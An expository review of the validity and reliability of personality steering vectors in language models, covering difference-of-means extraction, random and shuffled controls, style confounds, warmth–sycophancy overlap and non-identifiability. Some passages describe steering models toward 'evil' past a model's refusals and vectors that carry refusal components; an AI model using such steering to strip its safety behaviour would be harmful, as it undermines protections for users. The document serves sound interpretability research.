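# Validity and reliability of steering vectors for personality traits in language models

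## What is a personality steering vector, and what would make it valid and reliable?

A personality steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to make a trait such as sycophancy or extraversion stronger or weaker. The method doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or add instructions to the prompt. Researchers have built such vectors for dozens of traits, including humour, impoliteness and the empathy of a therapist.

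A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. At every layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds its own output to the input it received. The running total is called the residual stream. To steer the model, an experimenter adds another list of numbers to the stream, and the later layers process the sum like any other input.

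You can also picture a list of numbers as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The hypothesis behind steering is that a trait corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in that space, so that pushing activations along it makes the text show more of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) traces the technique to Rimsky and colleagues, who formalised steering with contrasting examples in 2024, and to Chen and colleagues, who extended it in 2025 to traits given as written descriptions. A vector from the 2025 procedure is called a persona vector. "Trait vector" is the broader term for any direction extracted for a named trait.

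### From a written description to a vector

The procedure begins with a plain-language definition of the trait, in this example sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues define a sycophantic model as one that defers too much to the user's views, agrees regardless of the evidence and avoids honest pushback, and a model at the low end as one that keeps to accurate positions and disagrees respectfully.

A strong language model then writes the materials. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for each trait, forty questions, and a rubric for scoring the answers. Half of the questions are used to extract the vector and the other half to test it.

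One prompt in each pair encourages the trait, and the other encourages its opposite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who adapted the method to models without chat training, describe a fictional man called Alex. In one version he gives up any opinion as soon as someone seems to disagree with it; in the other he prides himself on his honesty and changes his mind only when a reason persuades him. For chat models, the prompts are instructions to the assistant. The questions are neutral in that they contain no such instruction, but they do give the model a chance to show the trait. For example, one of the sycophancy questions in Zeng and colleagues invites the model to agree that social media have made society shallower.

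The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A closed commercial model can write the questions but can't supply the answers, because the vector is computed from the studied model's own activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, giving 100 responses per trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) generated 5,000 per trait in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*.

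Some responses do not do what their prompt asked, so an LLM judge (a language model that scores text using a written rubric) rates how strongly each one expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. Subbiah and colleagues keep responses to trait-eliciting prompts that score above 50 and responses to trait-suppressing prompts that score below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also require a minimum coherence score, which rates from 0 to 100 whether the text makes sense. Without the trait-score filter, an honest answer to a prompt meant to elicit sycophancy would be included in the sycophantic average.

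The rest is arithmetic. For each remaining response the researcher averages the activation at one layer over all the tokens of the response, then averages over the responses in each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation of responses that show the trait) − (mean activation of responses that lack it)

This is the difference of means. As an invented example, suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands, and the sycophantic responses averaged (2, 5, 1) and the honest ones (2, 1, 0). Then v = (0, 4, 1). The first entry is zero because both groups have the same average there. *SYNC* (2026) restates the procedure and argues that, because the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, averaging their differences cancels whatever they have in common and leaves the persona direction. But subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the groups, so it isolates the trait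 only if they differ in nothing else.

Vectors with the same label can be built in other ways. For its targeted sycophancy vector, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses a contrastive method that starts from multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic and one honest answer. The method takes the difference between activations at the final token of the prompt and uses no free-form responses.

### Steering and scoring

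To steer, the experimenter adds a scaled copy of the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, h′ is the activation it carries forward, and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. In the three-entry example, α = 0.5 turns an activation of (1, 1, 1) into (1, 3, 1.5). Zeng and colleagues add the scaled vector each time the model runs through its layers (a forward pass).

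The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. Feng and colleagues applied ten personality vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, at a fixed coefficient of 1. The trait-expression score averaged 50.5 with steering at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. For carelessness, the scores were 3.6, 84.4 and 17.5. The most effective layer also varies between models. Zeng and colleagues most often got their largest effects at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

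A larger coefficient can strengthen the trait but also make the text incoherent. To balance the two, Subbiah and colleagues tried coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20 on five questions. Among the combinations whose coherence averaged at least 75, they kept the one with the highest trait score, then refined its coefficient in steps of 0.1. Scores from such a search are a best case when measured on the questions used for tuning.

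Coefficients from different papers are not on the same scale. *Playing Devil's Advocate* scales every vector to length one and uses coefficients with a magnitude of 2,000 on Google's Gemma and 200 on Qwen. Moskvoretskii and colleagues express the coefficient as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer, while Feng and colleagues use the unscaled vector with α between −1 and 2. Interpreting a coefficient therefore requires knowing the length of the vector and the size of the activations it is added to.

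For the test, the steered model answers the held-out questions with no trait instruction in the prompt, and the judge scores the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instruct the judge to consider only the trait, to report refusals separately, and otherwise to return a single number. They use a second template for coherence. The result is usually the mean trait score with steering minus the mean without it.

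### What the method has in its favour

Trait scores usually do rise with the coefficient. Feng and colleagues tested ten poles of the Big Five, the five-dimension model of personality that is standard in psychology. Six of the ten show the range of outcomes:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
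| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Feng and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic for positive coefficients, which holds for eight of the ten traits. The other two, dependable and calm, start above 90 and have little room to rise. Self-interest rises at every step but only reaches 20.8, which they attribute to safety training.

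Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models. They called a trait steerable if its unsteered score was below 70 and the strongest steering added at least 10 points on average. 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b, including sycophancy in both. Most of the others (24 and 29 respectively) were traits that the model already showed strongly without steering, such as patience with a confused pupil. Steering failed for only a few traits, including "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, where the model refused to write the positive examples, so there was nothing to average.

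The procedure is also automatic. One paragraph of description is enough to generate the prompts, the questions and the rubric, which makes an inventory of 53 traits feasible. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full search over layers and coefficients takes around ten GPU-hours per trait. Using the resulting vector doesn't require retraining the model, and steering can be switched off by not adding the vector. On PersonalityBench, an existing benchmark for personality control, Feng and colleagues report mean scores of 9.60 for steering, 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning and 8.39 for a simple prompt.

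### Three uses of the same vector

People use trait vectors to steer models, to read their activations, and to guide training. When reading, if the activations that an input produces point strongly along v, then the model is recognising the concept in that input, as Subbiah and colleagues put it. For training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues mention monitoring fine-tuning and filtering out unsafe data. A developer who finds that a batch of examples lies far along the sycophancy direction might expect training on it to make the model more sycophantic, and might drop the batch.

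These uses need different evidence. A direction that reliably correlates with sycophantic text is enough for reading, which only has to detect the trait. Steering requires a direction that affects behaviour, and a direction can do this even if the unsteered model's activations vary little along it. Success in one use is therefore weak evidence for success in another. The following sections deal mainly with steering.

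### What it would take for a trait vector to be valid

Validity is the degree to which a vector, or a score, reflects the trait it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits also can't be observed directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute that a test supposedly reflects. In their example, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Further findings can distinguish between these interpretations. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also agree with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and they should not correlate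 with vocational aims, as scores on a test of ambition would.

A judge's score plays roughly the same role here as sweating did in the earlier example. "Adding v raised the sycophancy score by 40 points on these questions" describes an experimental result, while "v controls sycophancy" is a claim about a construct. The score might instead have risen because v made the text more enthusiastic or brought back the wording that the sycophantic system prompts induced. If v does control sycophancy, the steered model should abandon a correct answer when the user objects to it, and praise a weak essay when its author hopes for praise. Its answers to factual questions should stay much the same when the user hasn't voiced an opinion.

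A researcher can decline the larger claim and let the rubric define the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come close to this when they note that "persona" has no precise definition in this literature and define each persona with a description and a scoring rubric. Under such a definition, a researcher only has to show that the score rises. But the vector then gives no basis for predicting behaviour in situations outside the rubric, and people who want to reduce sycophancy care about those situations most. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test.

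The analogy with a test is limited because a steering vector changes the model's behavior rather than measuring it. Adding any sufficiently strong vector to the residual stream may change how a model writes, so a rise in the score means little without a comparison to a random vector of the same strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares its vectors with ten random ones at the same coefficient, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran random and shuffled controls. Zeng and colleagues list the lack of such controls as a limitation of their study, which is a reason to read their counts of 28 and 18 steerable traits only as the number of traits whose scores changed.

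*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) added the requirement that a test should not correlate too strongly with tests of other things. For a trait vector, discriminant validity is evidence that it changes its own trait more than others. A vector that raised warmth, humour and verbosity as much as sycophancy would pass a sycophancy test, but it would be wrong to call it a sycophancy vector. Some spillover is tolerable, since related traits go together in people and in text.

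Campbell and Fiske also showed how a measurement method can create the appearance of a trait. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. They reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, but peer ratings and word-association scores for the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. The children's ratings reflected a general good or bad opinion of a classmate far more than honesty or poise.

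The remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one matrix. For steering, this would mean applying several vectors and scoring several traits under each, using more than one kind of measurement, to check whether each vector changes its own trait more than the others under every method. This approach can be applied to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built such a matrix from two questionnaires, then compared the models' self-reports with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. The models were not steered, however.

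### What it would take for it to be reliable

Reliability is the degree to which a result stays the same under changes that should not matter. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between very different ways. *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) describes the two standard checks of reliability, which are giving the same test at two times (test-retest) and comparing the scores from two halves of one test (split-half).

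To check a vector's reliability, a researcher can extract it again from fresh responses to the same questions, or divide the questions into halves and build a vector from each. The two vectors should point in nearly the same direction and have similar effects when used for steering. Researchers usually compare the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors), and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

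Steering can be unreliable even when every extraction produces the same vector. A mean gain of 20 points could come from gains on every question, or from large gains on some questions and losses on others. Inputs on which the vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour are called anti-steerable, and averages hide them. Scoring must also be reliable, so the judge should give the same response a similar score on a second reading, and another competent judge should not differ widely. Meeting all these conditions doesn't guarantee validity, because a vector labelled "sycophancy" could be identical in every extraction and still capture enthusiasm instead.

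### The vector and the score that tests it

Nearly all the evidence about trait vectors depends on a score that may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. They imagined checking a test of compulsive rigidity against the ratings of a psychiatrist who had called an easy-going patient rigid partly because he straightened a blotter on the desk. For trait vectors, the LLM judge has the psychiatrist's role and can make similar mistakes. It will approve a vector that only adds warmth if it mistakes a warm tone for sycophancy. It can also miss real sycophancy by looking only for flattery, and so reject a vector that makes the model give up correct answers without flattering the user.

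The standard procedure makes such errors hard to notice because it builds the vector and its test from the same description, which is used to generate the prompts, the questions and the rubric. In Subbiah and colleagues, the judge that filters the extraction responses also scores the steered ones. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement between such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity. Feng and colleagues used a somewhat more independent test. They turned a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into new scenarios and found that steering coefficients correlated above 0.9 with the matching personality scores for most traits. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge from their main experiment, also rated these answers, though they did compare LLM judges with human experts.

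It may still be possible to validate a trait vector when the criterion is doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl noted that people first trusted the thermometer because its readings matched their sense of warmth. It later replaced that sense as the standard because its readings were more regular and fitted other facts, such as melting points. A trait vector could likewise replace the judge as the standard if its effects proved regular under measurements that share neither its prompts nor its judge. One such measurement is how often the steered model drops a correct answer when a user objects.

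## Does a trait vector capture the trait or the style of the prompts behind it?

A difference of means keeps every systematic difference between the two groups of responses, so a trait vector can also capture how a model acts out its prompt. When a system prompt asks for sycophancy, the model agrees with the user, but its responses may also be longer, warmer, less hedged and exaggerated, since the prompt asked for a character. If the honest responses lack these features, the vector will include all of them along with the sycophancy, and subtraction alone can't show which part is which.

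A trait vector can easily capture the style of the prompts behind it. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The requests differ in formality, but also in medium, reader and probably reply length. The persona-vector procedure mostly cancels out the topic, since both groups of responses answer the same questions, but not the manner that the system prompt induces. The trait-score filter doesn't remove this manner either, and may make the problem worse, because exaggerated responses are the easiest for a judge to recognise.

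Role-play seems to have its own theatrical style, and a persona vector may contain some of it whatever the trait, because an instruction to be evil or sycophantic is also an instruction to play a character. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (*Many Are My Names*, 2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, represents itself as the ordinary assistant, as an assigned character (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog) and as the narrator of a story. They found internal features that switch between a detached assistant and an immersed state. In ordinary conversations, the immersed state sometimes became active after the user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant's replies turned bizarre and theatrical. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly reports that steering a model far from its default persona often produces a mystical, theatrical style.

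For harmful traits, the positive and negative averages may differ in compliance as well as malice. A safety-trained model refuses some of the prompts that ask for the trait, and the filter drops those refusals, leaving only positive responses in which the model complied. When gpt-oss-20b refused every request for "evil" responses, Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned variant in which pressure to complete the task outweighs honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to a peak of 61.6, but they don't claim that it identifies a unique direction for harmfulness.

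### Why a contaminated vector still steers

Suppose an activation had only two entries, one for the trait and one for the length of the response. Let the trait-showing responses average (3, 4) and the others (1, 1). Then

v = (3, 4) − (1, 1) = (2, 3)

and most of the vector concerns length. Its cosine similarity with the trait axis (1, 0) is 2 / √(2² + 3²) = 2 / √13, or about 0.55. Yet steering with α = 1 still adds 2 to the trait entry, so the trait really does become stronger, and a perfectly accurate judge would say so. The same step adds 3 to the length entry, and an experimenter who scores only the trait will never notice.

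A rising trait score therefore shows that the vector has some component along the trait, or along something the judge scores as the trait. That component can be small. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from very early stages of a model's training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with vectors from the end of pretraining, but the early vectors could already steer the finished model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for roles such as a sceptic rivalled a targeted sycophancy vector at changing sycophancy, although every role vector's cosine similarity with the targeted one was below 0.17 in magnitude. Different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so successful steering does not establish which of them represents the trait.

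A wide gap between the two groups of responses doesn't guarantee that the vector captures the trait either. In the example, the difference in response length makes v almost twice as long as the trait alone would. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and the trait scores that steering achieved.

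### Controls that could separate trait from style

The simplest control is a random vector with the same norm (length) as the trait vector. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) ran this control on a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. Random vectors left one quality score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, one chart carried over from an earlier analysis averages the random vectors' results over all coefficients, including weak ones, so it may understate the effect of a random vector at the strength used for the roles.

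In another control, the experimenter shuffles the labels by assigning the same responses to the two groups at random, then builds a vector from them and steers with it. This removes the division by trait but keeps the texts and procedure the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both controls, while Zeng and colleagues ran neither and didn't test negative coefficients systematically.

Both controls are worth running, but the contaminated vector (2, 3) would pass them. Real activations have thousands of entries, and in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between a random vector and the trait axis is typically only about 0.016 in magnitude, far below the contaminated vector's 0.55. Shuffling would give two groups that both average about (2, 2.5), so their difference would be close to zero. Passing these controls shows that a vector carries information about how the two groups differ, but not that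 the difference is the trait.

To remove a confound, the experimenter has to hold it fixed. If the trait-showing responses in the example were as short as the others, their average would be (3, 1), and subtraction would give v = (2, 0), which contains only the trait. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does this for the Big Five, using 200 pairs of sentences per trait. The sentences in each pair show the trait's high and low poles but match in length, topic and syntax. The experimenter can do the same for tone, hedging or agreement with the user, but has to think of each one in advance.

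Trait cues in the extraction prompts need a separate control. The standard procedure averages activations over the response alone, but the model still draws on the system prompt as it processes each word of the response. The activations can therefore reflect an instruction to act sycophantically, for example. To control for this, an experimenter could generate the responses as usual, then pass them through the model again without the system prompt and record the activations from that second pass. Ready-made contrast sentences, like those in *Persona Non Grata*, avoid the problem because no instruction asks for the trait.

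Danilov and colleagues ran a more limited check on wording. They replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" in their role-play prompts, and discarded features at the affected positions that were active in fewer than 40% of the samples under any variation. This removes dependence on particular words, but the prompts still tell the model to play a role. Changing how the trait is elicited has larger effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that several elicitation strategies all produced vectors that steer, but each brought out different facets of the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a single trait, such as assertiveness, changes materially when the model plays a different character during extraction.

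Experimenters can also check for a specific confound after steering. *From Geometry to Behavior* tested whether its analogy vector merely simplified the text by applying it to creative-writing prompts that don't invite analogies. The outputs contained more analogies and stayed fluent, which is evidence against simplification. They also grew slightly, from 49 to 57 tokens. The added analogies could explain this increase, but the vector may also have a separate length component. If the positive responses are longer for many traits, those traits' vectors will share a component that runs from terse to elaborate text.

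### A graded test

A better vector should register how much of a trait is present as well as whether it is there. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested this while building a tool that shows people what personality a chatbot's system prompt is likely to produce. They made persona vectors for eight dimensions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. To score a new system prompt, they took the activation a at its final token and projected it onto the trait vector:

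s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here a · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score s is how far the activation extends in the trait direction.

For the test, Claude Haiku wrote system prompts meant to express each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts at each level. Karny and colleagues then fitted a straight line between level and score. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for, came out as follows:

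| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

This is evidence for the vectors, because a direction that registered only the presence of a persona instruction would have given all 25 prompts for a trait much the same score. The weak result for hallucination makes sense, because a model can't easily hallucinate more or less on request. Karny and colleagues add that refusals may have left fewer training examples for the safety-related traits.

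The test is less able to separate a trait from the language people use to ask for it. A prompt for level 5 empathy probably uses stronger and more emotional wording than a prompt for level 1, so a vector for emphatic wording would also track the levels. Claude Haiku wrote both the extraction prompts and the test prompts, so the two sets probably share habits of phrasing. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest average R² on these same prompts, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

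Shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and scores were stable only when prompts were written in complete, properly punctuated sentences. The graded test held length roughly constant by asking for three sentences every time, but users of the tool write prompts of any length.

These problems matter because Karny and colleagues used the persona scores to judge how well 80 participants predicted their own chatbots' traits. They concluded that people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, which assumes the scores are correct. The sycophancy vector had an R² of about 0.56 even on prompts written for the purpose, so some of the disagreement may come from the vector. The researchers also tested the vectors only for reading activations and did not steer with them.

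### Warmth and sycophancy

Any sycophancy vector may also capture warmth, since people who flatter usually do it warmly. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. Their motivating case is a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be kind to patients without agreeing to whatever they propose.

They built a warmth dataset of 1,000 prompts, each with five responses running from very cold to very warm. Within each set, the facts, the recommendation, the degree of agreement with the user and the expressed certainty were supposed to stay the same. The design thus holds hedging and agreeableness fixed, which few contrast sets attempt. The sycophancy examples came from an existing set of multiple-choice questions. Ogasawara and colleagues extracted a vector for each trait from Llama 2 7B Chat, steered the model,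 and counted how often it preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

| Steering | Sycophantic answer preferred | Warm answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, with orthogonalised vectors | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Steering against sycophancy lowered sycophancy by 39 points and warmth by 35. A developer who used this vector to make a therapy chatbot more honest would also have made it cold. Adding the warmth vector as well barely helped.

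Orthogonalising transforms the activations so that a step along one trait vector doesn't change the model's position along the other. This recovered some of the warmth but left it far below its starting level. The technique has had even less effect in other settings. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports negligible changes in behaviour after removing the overlap between trait vectors.

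Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this result to the examples. They believe that some items show both traits despite being written for only one, and their plot of the activations has almost no examples in the region for warm responses that aren't sycophantic. However, they had GPT-6 Astra review the 503 sets in which the response was supposed to contradict the user's belief, and it found no response at any level of warmth that endorsed the belief. This check would miss responses that correct the user's mistake but still flatter the user. They also suggest that high sycophancy and low warmth overlap inside the model, but this seems to predict that lowering sycophancy would raise warmth, which is the opposite of what they observed.

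The dataset also shows that style is hard to hold fixed, even when researchers try to. The very warm response was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, by 7.7 words on average. Ogasawara and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label responses as cold, neutral or warm. Always guessing the most common label would be right 40% of the time. A classifier given only the word count was right 48.3% of the time, one given seven surface features, including punctuation and counts of "we" and "you" words, reached 65.6%, and one given the full vocabulary reached 74.3%. The seven surface features were therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the full-vocabulary classifier's improvement over guessing.

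They recommend that steering datasets pass such an audit before use, and cite one relevant to hedging. Namjoo and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a classifier whose only inputs were the negation, hedging and length of the answers. It ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 71.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. A "truthfulness" vector extracted from those answers could therefore be partly a hedging vector. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs in which these features most strongly gave away the correct answer, the classifier's figure fell to 52.8%.

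### Taking vectors apart

A researcher can try to list what a vector contains instead of guessing at confounds. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a concept that people can recognise.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained the autoencoder on the differences that make up a steering vector. They computed these differences by pairing each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtracting. Then they steered with each learned direction separately and had a language model describe what changed. One vector, built from the difference between very unsafe and safe exchanges, contained components related to rejecting requests,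 and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is direct evidence that a vector named for something else can contain refusal.

Hiramatsu and colleagues' method is less informative about style. After finding the components, they discard those without a clear, relevant meaning, which they note may capture subtle shifts of style or tone. That is sensible for finding usable directions, but someone checking a sycophancy vector for a change of tone would want to look at the discarded components. The researchers also worked with safety data and medical questions, so we can't tell from their results how much of a persona vector is style.

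Danilov and colleagues come closer to answering this, though they studied assigned characters and did not decompose trait vectors. Of the 225 features that passed their filters at a middle layer, over a third affected style, with 48 setting the tone of the text and 35 making it more vivid and literary. Another 24 introduced subject matter, such as machinery or animals.

An autoencoder doesn't remove the confound by itself. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) looks for personality features by ranking an autoencoder's features by how much their activity differs between high and low expression of a trait. If the high-trait texts are also longer, a feature for length will rank near the top. The difference of means has the same weakness, but the ranking lists features separately, which gives a reader a chance to spot features that don't reflect the trait.

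### When style belongs to the trait

A defender of persona vectors could argue that much of this style is part of the trait rather than contamination. Impoliteness consists largely of rude wording, so removing that wording from an impoliteness vector would leave little. Warm people say "you" and "we" more often, so a warmth vector that raises those counts may be working as it should. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that intervening on only a few attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) was enough to control personas, and named them style modulation heads. If models express personas through style, removing style from a persona vector may be the wrong goal.

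This reply is convincing for some traits, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot about what the vectors do. Steering certainly works well for styles. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone were among the ten most steerable traits in both models tested by Subbiah and colleagues. In the two models tested by Zeng and colleagues, hyperbole ranked first, and impoliteness came close behind in Qwen3-8B.

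*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that persona directions encode dispositions and not surface style. It found that vectors for traits such as callousness and arrogance raised hostility, while vectors for traits such as patience and supportiveness raised emotional attunement. This pattern is too specific to come from a random disturbance. But readers judge hostility and attunement mainly from tone, so the result doesn't show whether the vectors encode a disposition or a style. *DeSRPA* (2026) trains the two separately for role-playing voice agents, with personality vectors at layer 15 and a style vector at layer 20, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the labels only reflect what the designers intended each vector to do.

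Experimenters can separate trait from style by testing whether the behaviour that defines the trait depends on the stylistic component of the vector. For example, if a sycophancy vector includes a length component, an experimenter can subtract it, steer with what remains, and count how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. If the count stays the same, length was a confound. The experimenter can then steer with the length component alone. If the sycophancy score rises while the model keeps its correct answers, the judge has been scoring long answers as sycophantic.

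The result might be different for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Ogasawara and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If steering towards warmth also made a model give up correct answers, the overlap between warmth and sycophancy would partly reflect how models work, and cleaner examples wouldn't remove it. In Ogasawara and colleagues' study, sycophancy went from 85.0% to 84.5% with the warmth vector, but it started so high that it had little room to rise.

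The most useful outcome measures are those that style can't affect. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds vectors for altruism and forgiveness from responses to moral dilemmas. It evaluates them by judges' ratings and by what the model does in games, such as how much money it shares, which doesn't depend on how generous its prose sounds. Multiple-choice answers are also useful because a bare choice between A and B has no tone or length. The sycophancy vector in Ogasawara and colleagues did affect more than style, because it moved the model's choices from 85% sycophantic to 46%. But they extracted it from multiple-choice items with no persona instruction. A persona vector built from free-form role-play would have to pass the same test separately, with the answer positions randomised, as theirs were, so that a preference for one letter couldn't be mistaken for a trait.

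## Would a second extraction give the same vector?

Extracting a trait vector again, from new responses, new prompts or a new setting, is like giving a pupil a second version of the same test. The two vectors may point in nearly the same direction, or they may point in different directions and still change the model's behaviour in the same way. Different directions are acceptable to a developer who only wants to steer the model. But finding a different vector that works equally well casts doubt on a claim that the first was the model's own representation of sycophancy.

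### Repeating the same procedure

Chance alone makes two extractions differ, because the model writes different responses each time. Suppose the true averages of the two groups of responses lie a distance D apart, and a single response typically lies a distance s from its own group's average. With n independent responses in each group, the expected cosine between two extractions is roughly

cosine ≈ D² / (D² + 2s²/n)

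Here D² is the squared length of the part the two vectors share, and 2s²/n is the squared length of the random error in each. If D were half of s, for example, the expected cosine would be 0.56 with ten responses per group, 0.93 with a hundred and 0.99 with a thousand. Filtering out responses makes n smaller, so a strict filter can make a vector less repeatable.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues came close to simply repeating the extraction. They built vectors for four traits in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and then built them again with a different LLM judge filtering the responses. The two vectors for each trait had a cosine of about 0.93 or more. For "evil" they also compared three prompt formats, and the cosine between the two judges' vectors was lowest (0.928) for the format in which only 14% of the response pairs passed the filter. The formula predicts lower agreement for that format if the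 other formats supplied more responses.

These figures are high, but both extractions used the same prompts and questions, so any confound in those materials would appear both times. Detecting it requires different prompts and questions.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can single out one steering vector. They call a vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from scaled copies, produces the same outputs for every prompt and coefficient, and their theorem is that steering vectors are not identifiable.

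The outputs in question are the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the push:

logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + αJv

The Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation. Each number in J is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one activation entry increases. Multiplying J by the vector v gives the effect of v on all the logits.

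Now suppose that some direction v₀ has no effect on any logit, so that Jv₀ = 0. Such directions make up the null space of J. Adding v₀ to the steering vector gives

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the logits come out the same as with v alone. Since v₀ can have any length, there are infinitely many such vectors, and they generally aren't multiples of v. For example, if activations had two entries and the only logit were three times the first entry, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) would both raise it by 3. Their cosine similarity is 1/√26, or about 0.20.

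The proof has three stated assumptions. The later layers must respond smoothly enough for the linear approximation to hold, the prompts must vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and J must not be zero, since otherwise steering would do nothing. None of these assumptions guarantees that a null space exists. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and activations of only a few thousand entries, every direction could in principle affect some logit.

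Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank of J (the number of directions with a sizeable effect) is much lower in practice. But the directions this count leaves out can still have small effects. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged for every prompt, whereas the proof uses one null space for all of them. It is therefore plausible that many directions have little effect on the output, but this is an approximate claim and not a strict theorem.

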